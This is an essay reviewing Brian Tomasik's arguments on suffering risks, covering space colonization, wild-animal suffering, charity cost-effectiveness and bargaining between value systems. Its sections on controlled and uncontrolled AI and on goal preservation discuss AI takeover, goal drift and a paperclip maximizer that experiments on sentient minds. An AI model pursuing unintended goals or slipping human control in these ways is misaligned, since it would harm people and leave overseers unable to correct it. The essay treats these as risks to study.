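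The most familiar danger is that settlers could spread wildlife. They might terraform planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, or send out capsules of microbes to seed life around other stars. Tomasik believes that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so he would strongly dislike a galaxy full of wildlife. Pearce hopes for "cosmic rescue missions", probes that would relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea, but nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists might object, and scattering capsules is easier than running a rescue. He also suspects that terraforming will hardly matter, because it would take thousands of years and he expects human-level digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, within a few hundred.

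Computers could hold far more simulated animals than planets could hold real ones. A civilization curious about alien life might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, and one preparing for war might simulate battles in detail to predict the winner. How much suffering this involves depends on how detailed the simulations are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay that asks the same question about AI, Tomasik observes that even a supercomputer simulates the folding of one protein far more slowly than the protein folds. By extension, a computer that tracked every particle of a planet would probably have to be bigger than the planet. Simulators would need shortcuts, such as modeling most of the planet crudely and saving the detail for its organisms, which are the part that might suffer.

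Suffering subroutines could arise in any advanced AI, whoever built it, if algorithms that resemble pain turn out to be useful. Tomasik thinks a robot that must navigate and avoid damage might well feel something like stress or fear. But he also thinks there may be less of this suffering once a factory runs smoothly, because it may need only simple machines that repeat fixed steps, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might do without consciousness altogether, because people need conscious attention mainly for new tasks, and little would be new to it. Tomasik has some sympathy with this argument, but expects that such an AI would still devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and strategy.

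Tomasik suspects that something nobody has thought of may outweigh all of these. One speculative possibility is that a civilization could create new universes in a laboratory, each with its own living things. He doesn't know whether physics allows this, but he gives the possibility a lot of weight because the amount of suffering could be so large.

Some people see our ignorance as a reason to pursue expansion, since wiser descendants could stop if it turned out to be bad. Tomasik replies that if those descendants discovered a huge new source of computing power, most of them would probably use it to run more minds. Still, some discoveries could count in favor of an advanced civilization, since people might find that routine physical processes contain suffering and learn to redesign them with few resources. He gives perhaps a 10 percent chance that after enough reflection he would come to see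 suffering in significant parts of the physical world.

### The 70 percent estimate

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This estimate leaves out happiness, which he accepts colonization would plausibly increase too, so an ordinary utilitarian could agree with it and still want to colonize space. The estimate also doesn't account for how much suffering would be added or prevented, so a 30 percent chance of preventing a great deal of suffering could outweigh a 70 percent chance of adding a little.

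Tomasik argues that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and that a civilization that harvested more could run vastly more computation. So even if every planet within reach had suffering animals, and humanity set out to rescue them all, he expects that total suffering would rise unless the new computations contained extremely little of it. For example, if the rescuers ran a million times as much computation as the biology they replaced, they would have to keep suffering per unit of computation below a millionth of nature's level. Nobody knows whether a well-meaning civilization would manage that, and Tomasik gives no estimate.

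In *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013), he turns to people who do count happiness. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story, the joy of the city of Omelas depends on keeping one child locked up in misery. When Tomasik read it in 2006, he decided that the arrangement wasn't as bad as it seemed, given all the joy elsewhere in the city. He now asks why readers who would not inflict severe suffering on someone to create happy people would help bring about a future in which nature and society do the same. He thinks the comparison makes space colonization look too good, because he expects colonization to produce far more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas does.

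One could reply that the child's misery is certain, whereas a future civilization might abolish suffering. Tomasik answers that the people of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, and that no one can eliminate the risk. This answer is reasonable, but it also applies to life on Earth. Anyone who has children helps continue a world in which some people suffer terribly. Tomasik can accept that conclusion because he thinks nonexistence harms nobody, but many readers who condemn Omelas would not accept it.

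### If extraterrestrials would come instead

If humans stay at home, another species might colonize the same region and do more harm. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilization, partly because people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. He assigns a harm of 1 to colonization by extraterrestrials and 0.5 to colonization guided by humane values. But humane values might lose control on Earth, either through competition or because an AI takes over, and he sets the harm at 1 in that case as well. If the probability of losing is Q, the expected harm of colonizing is

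Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5

With Q at 0.5, this comes to 0.75. If humanity stays home, the expected harm is P, the probability that others come instead. Colonizing is therefore better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, given how little anyone knows about why we see no other civilizations.

He suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q, considering how often the dominant powers on Earth have changed. P has to exceed 0.9 if Q is 0.8, but only 0.6 if Q is 0.2. He also works out a version in which extraterrestrials are as likely as humans to lose control to an AI. Even if that AI caused no suffering, P would have to exceed 0.5.

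Vinding's *From AI to distant probes* gives a reason to take other civilizations seriously. If one civilization sends probes to a thousand planets with life at roughly our stage, the chance that we are the explorers rather than one of the thousand is 1 in 1,001. But this calculation applies only if some civilization explores, so it can't be used to find a value for P. Probes could also observe a planet without colonizing its surroundings.

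The weakest assumption is that humane colonization would do only half as much harm. Tomasik suggests that it might do more, because people would tend to build minds like their own, whose suffering we would care about most. If humane colonization did 1.2 units of harm, colonizing would do 1.1 units on average, which is worse than staying home even if extraterrestrials were certain to come. The calculation also assumes that one set of values will control everything. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from a group that studies the long-term future, raises the possibility that different groups will divide up the resources, in which case humane values could shape part of the future without controlling all of it.

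### Controlled and uncontrolled AI

Tomasik calls AI "controlled" if it pursues goals that some group of humans chose, and "uncontrolled" if it pursues goals nobody intended. In his view, an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering even after killing all life. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Tomasik argues that it would still have reason to study physics, prepare for aliens and run its mines, so it would create digital scientists and robot workers. Having less empathy than humans, it might also experiment on sentient creatures.

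He made up scores for both kinds of AI, in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented.

| Source | Uncontrolled | Controlled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and other science | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Preserving wild animals | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
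| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Enlarging the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

The −100 for valued simulations covers cases like violent games with conscious characters, or a spider eating insects on the ceiling at a simulated party. Paperclips can lie inert once the AI has made them, but human pleasures need continual computation.

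By these scores, controlled AI is slightly worse. But Tomasik evidently doesn't rely on the totals, since he writes later in the essay that a first calculation may favor AI with human values. Small revisions also change the totals a great deal. Without the entries for enlarging the universe, they are −110 for uncontrolled AI and −158.2 for controlled AI. An uncontrolled AI that wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, might prefer a smaller universe. In that case, he suggests changing its entry for enlarging the universe from −100 to perhaps +50, which would make its total −60.

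Tomasik gives only a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering in expectation. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding cites this estimate and says the debate has produced no clear consensus. He contrasts this with the common assumption among supporters of a pause in AI development that a human-controlled future would obviously be far better.

An AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one with random goals. For example, an AI designed to create huge numbers of happy simulated people might simulate them in too little detail, to save computing power, and drive them mad. An AI that makes paperclips would almost never do this, because its goals have nothing to do with people. Designers who kept control of their AI could fix the mistake. The danger may therefore be greatest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not enough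 to control it, so early progress in AI safety could increase this risk. Tomasik doesn't estimate how likely it is. An AI with most human values would presumably also have some dislike of suffering, which might make such outcomes less common.

### Whether humane values would last

Even if designers succeed, their AI's goals may change later. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* considers whether an advanced civilization could prevent this. A capable agent has good reason to try. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from making it enjoy burning books. Digital minds could also preserve their goals by making exact copies of themselves. Once a civilization had fixed its goals, it would tend to keep them, much as a golf ball that rolls into a hole tends to stay there.

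Tomasik nevertheless thinks preserving goals looks difficult. A society of many interacting AIs may have no single goal to protect, and software is easier to alter than a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, also notes that if each self-modification has a small, independent probability p of corrupting an AI's goals, those goals survive n modifications with probability (1 − p)^n. After a billion modifications, this is about 37 percent if p is one in a billion, but only about 0.005 percent if p is one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI must prove its changes correct. Tomasik doubts this is feasible for the messy learning systems he expects people to build.

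Tomasik thinks values may drift so far that they become almost alien to us before any civilization manages to lock them in. He imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will keep getting longer forever. People who expect compassion to keep growing may be making the same mistake.

*AGI and lock-in* argues, to the contrary, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let institutions pursue almost any values with great stability. Earlier civilizations could pass on their knowledge only through speech and writing, but AGI would make it possible to preserve entire minds. Forethought also argues that values and institutions might become fixed this century. These arguments would answer Tomasik's doubts about whether goals can be preserved, but not his doubts about whose goals would survive. If he is right that human values will mostly be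 gone by then, Q in the extraterrestrial calculation should be well above 0.5.

### His forecasts about AI

In a hard takeoff, one AI project quickly becomes superintelligent, while in a soft takeoff, AI transforms society gradually through many actors. Tomasik leaned toward a hard takeoff until early 2014, when a friend pointed out how much computing power human-level minds would need. He later gave a soft takeoff a 70 percent probability. Tomasik argues that AI has nearly always advanced in small steps, and that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, so it would do better to specialize and trade.

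The usual argument for a hard takeoff is that AIs will start to improve themselves. While human engineers do the work, an AI's intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. Once AIs take over, the rate is proportional to I, dI/dt = kI, so growth becomes exponential. Tomasik objects that the conclusion depends on the constants. Suppose I starts at 1 and human engineers add 1 unit a year. Exponential growth from the same starting point would take about 650 years to overtake human-driven growth if k were 0.01 a year, but about two and a half years if k were 0.5. He considers the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them a stronger argument for a fast takeoff, but expects that many groups would have those advantages.

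In 2014 Tomasik also graphed forecasters' views on takeoff against their years of work on commercial software. He picked people whose views he knew and estimated their experience from what he could find online or learn by email. With later additions, the graph covers 23 people, including Tomasik. The more experienced ones tended to expect a softer takeoff, though Richard Loosemore, with about three decades in software, expected a rapid one. Tomasik spent a few hours on the graph, computed no statistics and warned that it doesn't prove either side right. For comparison, he cites a survey of AI experts whose median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

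Tomasik's median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in about 90 years, and he said he would be surprised to see it within 50. In November 2015 he added that he increasingly expected AI to develop slowly, like the internet, with powerful software tools appearing long before competent autonomous agents. In one scenario, which he stressed was made up, digital assistants match human personal assistants in most tasks by 2065.

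Capable AI agents have arrived decades earlier than Tomasik expected. Companies already use them to write software and to help with AI research. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and its author calls this relatively bearish.

Tomasik's prediction that many actors would share in AI's development has held up better. Several American companies have models of similar ability, and Chinese developers release models that are some months behind. AI abilities have also improved unevenly, as he expected. But a handful of companies lead the field, which is far from the society-wide process he described. A company whose AI speeds up its research could also still pull ahead. Tomasik did not think a soft takeoff would be safe either, because machines could first become useful trading partners, then put people out of business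 and slowly gain political power.

### What later researchers kept and changed

After Althaus and Gloor named s-risks in 2016, other researchers kept Tomasik's concern with the far future but organized the dangers differently. Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss the suffering risks that superintelligence might prevent separately from those it might cause. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, distinguishes s-risks that arise as side effects, those caused by someone who wants to do harm, and those that occur in nature. His classification gives deliberate cruelty more prominence than Tomasik does, whose scenarios mostly involve side effects and whose scores attribute only 15 units to sadists.

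For years, the Center on Long-Term Risk has looked for ways to reduce suffering from AI other than making AI pursue its designers' goals. This makes sense for anyone as unsure as Tomasik whether human control of AI would reduce suffering.

Supporters of space colonization have also addressed s-risks. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future should include them. It also warns that people may take the skeptical arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

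## Choosing what to do: cooperation, animals and charity under uncertainty

Tomasik thinks space colonization is about 70 percent likely to cause more suffering than it reduces, but he would rather bargain with its supporters than campaign against it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) writes that he is willing to let others settle space because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering.

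### What each side gains from a bargain

In his main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to prevent the suffering in them. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so if they are equally strong, each can expect 50 from fighting. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists consider this about 60 percent as good as victory, both sides get about 60 for certain.

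Both sides can also gain from splitting the universe if each extra share matters less to them than the one before. Suppose each side values its share at the square root of its size. A winner-takes-all contest gives each side an even chance of getting everything or nothing, which is worth 0.5 on average. An even split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each side. People buy insurance for the same reason. Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation, and says the essay draws heavily on Shulman's ideas.

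It is less clear that suffering reducers fit this second case. Tomasik argues that they need only modest computing power, for research into reducing suffering, because they don't want to fill the universe with anything. But they also care about what happens in everyone else's share, and a second galaxy full of suffering is as bad as the first. They would gain mainly when the other side gives up something it hardly values. For example, they could offer some of the stars they might otherwise have won to factions that agreed to replace painful algorithms with slightly less efficient painless ones.

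Each side's share depends on its power. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, and a deal worth w to the welfarists leaves the ecologists with 100 − w²/100. Under a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, the two sides choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over what they could expect from fighting. The welfarists get about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists get 88 instead of 80. The animals have no bargaining power, so their interests count only as far as powerful people care about them. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way to avoid it.

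### When bargains hold and when they fail

A bargain is useful only if both sides keep it. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Over ten rounds against someone who begins by cooperating and then copies your last move, constant cheating earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while constant cooperation earns 10 × 3 = 30.

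Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma favored strategies that never cheated first but did retaliate. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should offer help to other value systems first, and withdraw it temporarily if nobody reciprocates. He admits that a race for the first general AI is closer to a single round. Competitors have many chances to cooperate along the way, but a winner who controlled everything would have no later round to fear. He calls making compromises work in such conditions an urgent area for research.

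Some agents would refuse even an enforceable deal. For example, an agent that valued a brain by the square of its size would get a quarter of the maximum value from half of all matter, but could expect half the maximum from an even chance of getting all of it, so it would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People with sacred values are a more familiar case. They often become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

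Distance would also be a problem, because one round of negotiation across our supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years, and inspectors could hardly check what happened in the meantime. Tomasik therefore thinks the best time to agree is before the first probes leave. But such an agreement would have to bind the settlers' descendants for billions of years, and he doubts that an advanced civilization can preserve its goals for that long.

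In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik tries to estimate the value of more cooperation to people who want to reduce suffering. He asks readers not to compare the result with ordinary cost-effectiveness figures, because his inputs are so arbitrary.

### Spreading values, avoiding conflict and slowing down

A suffering reducer might prefer to convert people instead of bargaining with them. Tomasik considers this cooperative when the audience welcomes it. People persuaded by a good argument benefit by their own standards, unlike people swayed by deceptive images or ominous music. Two opposing lobbies that rely on such tricks would both do better if they cut part of their campaigns and gave the money to a cause they agree on.

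Many altruists who think about the far future put preventing human extinction first. Tomasik has less reason to, since he would probably prefer that nobody colonized space. Changing people's values could reduce suffering in whatever future arrives, but later generations may reverse the change. He concedes that preventing extinction is less likely to be undone, so someone who values humanity's survival could reasonably be more confident that their work will last.

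Tomasik's interest in compromise also leads him to support some conventional causes. He thinks limiting climate change may matter for the far future because it could help the major powers that develop advanced AI reach agreements. He also worries that alarming the world's militaries could start an AI arms race and multiply funding for unsafe research by 10 or even 100. Even someone who wants to reduce suffering and doesn't mind an empty universe has reason to prevent wars and disasters that humanity would survive, because the survivors might be less willing to cooperate.

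Tomasik favors what he calls differential intellectual progress, which means advancing wisdom and social institutions ahead of powerful technology. He would like governments to spend less on AI research, and expects slower progress to do more good than harm. Yet he advised against lobbying for restrictions on AI developers, at least in the short term, because he saw the developers as the allies safety advocates most needed.

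### Which AI projects to support

Tomasik scores eight kinds of work on AI out of 10, as rough guesses of their value to suffering reducers.

| Project | Score |
|---|---:|
| Research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering | 10 |
| AI safety work aimed at avoiding huge amounts of suffering | 10 |
| Controlling AI and giving it the intended values | 4 |
| Studying and steering the economics and politics of AI's arrival | 3 |
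| Promoting cooperation over which values AI should have | 2 |
| Making the arrival of brain emulations (digital copies of brains) safer | 2 |
| Influencing the morals of people likely to control AI | 2 |
| Promoting a single dominant power over several competing ones | 1 |

The first score follows from his estimate of a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would mean less suffering. When the odds are that close, finding out more before taking sides could be worth a great deal. He lists no drawbacks to this research, but it might not settle anything. He expected it to take five to ten years, and more than a decade after he began the essay, there is still no consensus.

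Tomasik's score of 2 for cooperation is surprising, since he elsewhere calls compromise one of the most important projects for suffering reducers. He explains that an AI built on what humanity would want after reflection is very hard to achieve, and that millions of altruists already work on the political problems involved. He also gives a 2 to influencing the morals of whoever controls AI, because he considers it uncooperative, like taking more than one's share of a common resource.

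Suffering-focused safety includes designing AI that "fails safe", meaning it wouldn't spread much suffering even if humans lost control of it. In one of Tomasik's proposals, the AI's goal is to be 70 percent sure of having made one paperclip and then to shut down its plans for colonizing space. An AI that had to make as many paperclips as possible would never finish, and one that had to be certain it had made a single paperclip might keep studying physics to make sure the paperclip was real. The 70 percent target is meant to let the AI stop.

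Tomasik admits that anyone able to stop an AI from colonizing space could probably have controlled it in the first place, since the two problems look about equally hard. Other people might also not want a safeguard against colonization. He guesses that even if AI killed everyone, most AI scientists would still want it to spread life and complexity through space.

### Why charities seldom differ astronomically

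In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, Tomasik argues that many charities probably differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and charities in the same field by a factor of less than about 5. He was replying to claims that shaping the far future is 10^30 times more important than helping now. Ordinary charity might seem negligible compared with work on AI if the far future could contain vastly more suffering than the present.

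His first reason is that charities have side effects. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 per dollar on its main goal and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good, not 1,000 times. The gap shrinks this much because B's side effects total six times its main effect. If they had totaled −0.9 instead, B's total would have been 0.1, and A would have been 10,300 times as good. Tomasik allows for such cases but regards them as rare.

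He also argues that people and ideas move between causes. If 5 percent of the people who join a less useful cause later move to a better one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5 percent as much as recruiting for the second, even if the first achieves nothing. An outstanding charity can often find other donors, so any one person's gift makes less difference. In 2014, he guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year. He predicted that much more money would follow and that early work would be a tiny part of the total. By late 2017 he thought this had largely come true.

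By contrast, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) note in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness* that some charities save many more lives than others for the same money. This is compatible with Tomasik's position, because lives saved are only one of the effects he adds up. But nobody has measured most of the other effects, so his limit of 100 is a judgment about how much they probably matter.

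### What simulations do to the far future's lead

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Tomasik gives perhaps the strongest concrete argument for short-term help. Advanced civilizations might run simulations of planets like ours, so many copies of you may exist, some on the real Earth and others in simulations, all making the same choices. If you prevent insects from suffering now, every copy does too, and all of them help. If you instead try to improve the far future, only the copies on the real Earth can succeed, because most simulations would end too soon.

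He compares the two kinds of action with this ratio:

far-future impact / short-term impact = T × D / (E/N + F)

E is the amount of sentience on Earth in the near term, and N is the average amount in a civilization's far future. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future sentience, for instance because future experiences may be more intense. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. F is the share of future sentience found in simulations of planets that are about to colonize space.

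Tomasik sets T at 10^4, in case a tiny part of the future contains extremely intense experiences. He sets D at 10^-3, combining a factor of 0.1 for the risk of doing harm by mistake with a factor of 0.01 for the chance that later generations will undo the work. He sets F at 10^-6. E/N is so small, perhaps 10^-30, that it drops out, and the ratio is

10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7

The far future still matters more, by a factor of ten million. Without simulations, F would be 0 and the ratio would be 10^31. A bigger future no longer raises the ratio much, because a civilization with twice the computing power would also run twice as many simulations. The argument doesn't require confidence that we are simulated. Even a 1 percent chance that such simulations are common would lower the ratio from 10^31 to roughly 10^9.

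Tomasik says that other inputs could bring the ratio below 1, but changing F alone could not. With his values, T × D is 10, and F can't exceed 1, so the ratio favors the far future by about ten to one or more. Someone would favor short-term help only if they also thought that future experiences are less intense than he assumes, or that the far future is harder to influence.

### Suffering in the wild

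Tomasik's example of short-term help in that essay is replacing a lawn with gravel so that fewer insects come into existence. The reasoning goes back to *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009), where he argues that wild animals probably suffer more than they enjoy life. A cod may produce a million young, but in a stable population, on average only one survives to replace each parent. The rest die, usually very early. Most wild animals belong to small species that reproduce this way, and Tomasik doubts that a few days or weeks of life can make up for a painful death.

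Many of the young may die before they can feel anything. Tomasik replies that some are surprisingly capable at an early age. A female striped bass produces nearly half a million eggs, and the young begin hunting tiny crustaceans a few days after hatching. This makes some early suffering plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the half million live that long.

He also cited a proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that, under certain assumptions, evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) identified an error in the proof. The corrected model leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. Tomasik added a note about the correction to his essay.

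Tomasik (2016) draws the most contested conclusion from this work in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*. He argues that if most wild animals' lives are bad and people can't greatly improve them, the remaining option is to have fewer wild animals. He acknowledges that burning a rainforest causes terrible suffering at first, but expects this to be outweighed by the suffering that smaller populations prevent in later decades. Some changes, such as irrigating a desert or polluting a clear lake with nutrients, can instead increase the number of animals. He later regretted using the word "habitat" in the title because what matters is how much plant growth is available to feed animals.

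The essay relies partly on Ng's original proof, and Tomasik last revised the essay substantially in 2017, before the correction. Ng opposed habitat destruction, hoping people would eventually learn to help wild animals. Tomasik doubts this will happen without "god-like technology", which would probably make biological life a small part of the total anyway.

The philosopher Michael Plant objected that nobody can show that suffering predominates in nature. He gave the example of a zebra that lives 25 years and spends six minutes being eaten. For those minutes to outweigh the rest, each would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute of the rest of its life is good. Plant also said that Tomasik described the deaths of zebras but relied on the numbers of insects, which may feel much less or nothing at all.

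Tomasik answered that zebras live about nine years on average, which lowers the figure to roughly 790,000. But his main reply was that, to him, a minute of being eaten alive obviously matters more than millions of minutes of mild happiness. He accepted that others find the opposite obvious, and said there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide. Plant responded that if so, Tomasik can't claim as a fact that there is more suffering than happiness.

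Plant is right about this, and Tomasik largely concedes it. He says he wants to show people with ordinary values why they might also judge nature bad overall. His own support for smaller populations hardly depends on that judgment, because he is close to a strong negative utilitarian. But anyone who gives happiness substantial weight needs better evidence before welcoming the loss of a forest.

Tomasik recommends research and persuasion more than destroying wilderness, because many people value wilderness and he doesn't want to turn them against the cause of reducing suffering. In *Does the Animal-Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation?*, Tomasik (2013) worries that animal advocacy may create more defenders of wilderness. He would start with receptive audiences such as philosophers and animal activists, and thinks a warning against spreading wildlife into space could reach the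 wider public, since people wouldn't have to change their daily lives to heed it.

### Food, money and where to give

Tomasik also compares animal foods by the direct suffering caused per kilogram. To illustrate with round numbers, a chicken that lives 45 days and yields 2 kilograms of meat accounts for 22.5 days of life per kilogram, while a steer that lives 450 days and yields 225 kilograms accounts for only 2. Leaving aside the pain of slaughter, beef would cause more suffering per kilogram only if a day of the steer's life were more than eleven times as bad as a day of the chicken's.

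Tomasik is unsure whether eating less meat helps animals overall, because of the effects on wild animals. Livestock graze about a quarter of the world's ice-free land, and he sees a strong possibility that beef production prevents more suffering in the wild than it causes on farms. He is more confident about reforms that leave the number of animals roughly unchanged, such as better conditions in laboratories and fewer botched slaughters.

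Tomasik's essay *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* made the first explicit case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. An activist with a high salary may be able to pay for more work than she could do herself. Tomasik suggests this path to people who enjoy building software more than thinking about AI safety. But his point about other donors applies here too, so earning to give works best for causes that few people fund.

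Tomasik is also cautious about large claims about fundraising. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, estimated that it would generate about $60 for top charities per dollar spent. Using less optimistic inputs, Tomasik got about $20. He suspects that even a good organization of this kind is no more than about five times as cost-effective as a good ordinary charity.

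On his site, Tomasik recommends the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, both of which he advises, for work on future suffering. He also lists Animal Ethics for wild animals and the Humane Slaughter Association for farmed ones. He most trusts reforms like more humane slaughter, because they make deaths less painful however farming turns out to affect wildlife.
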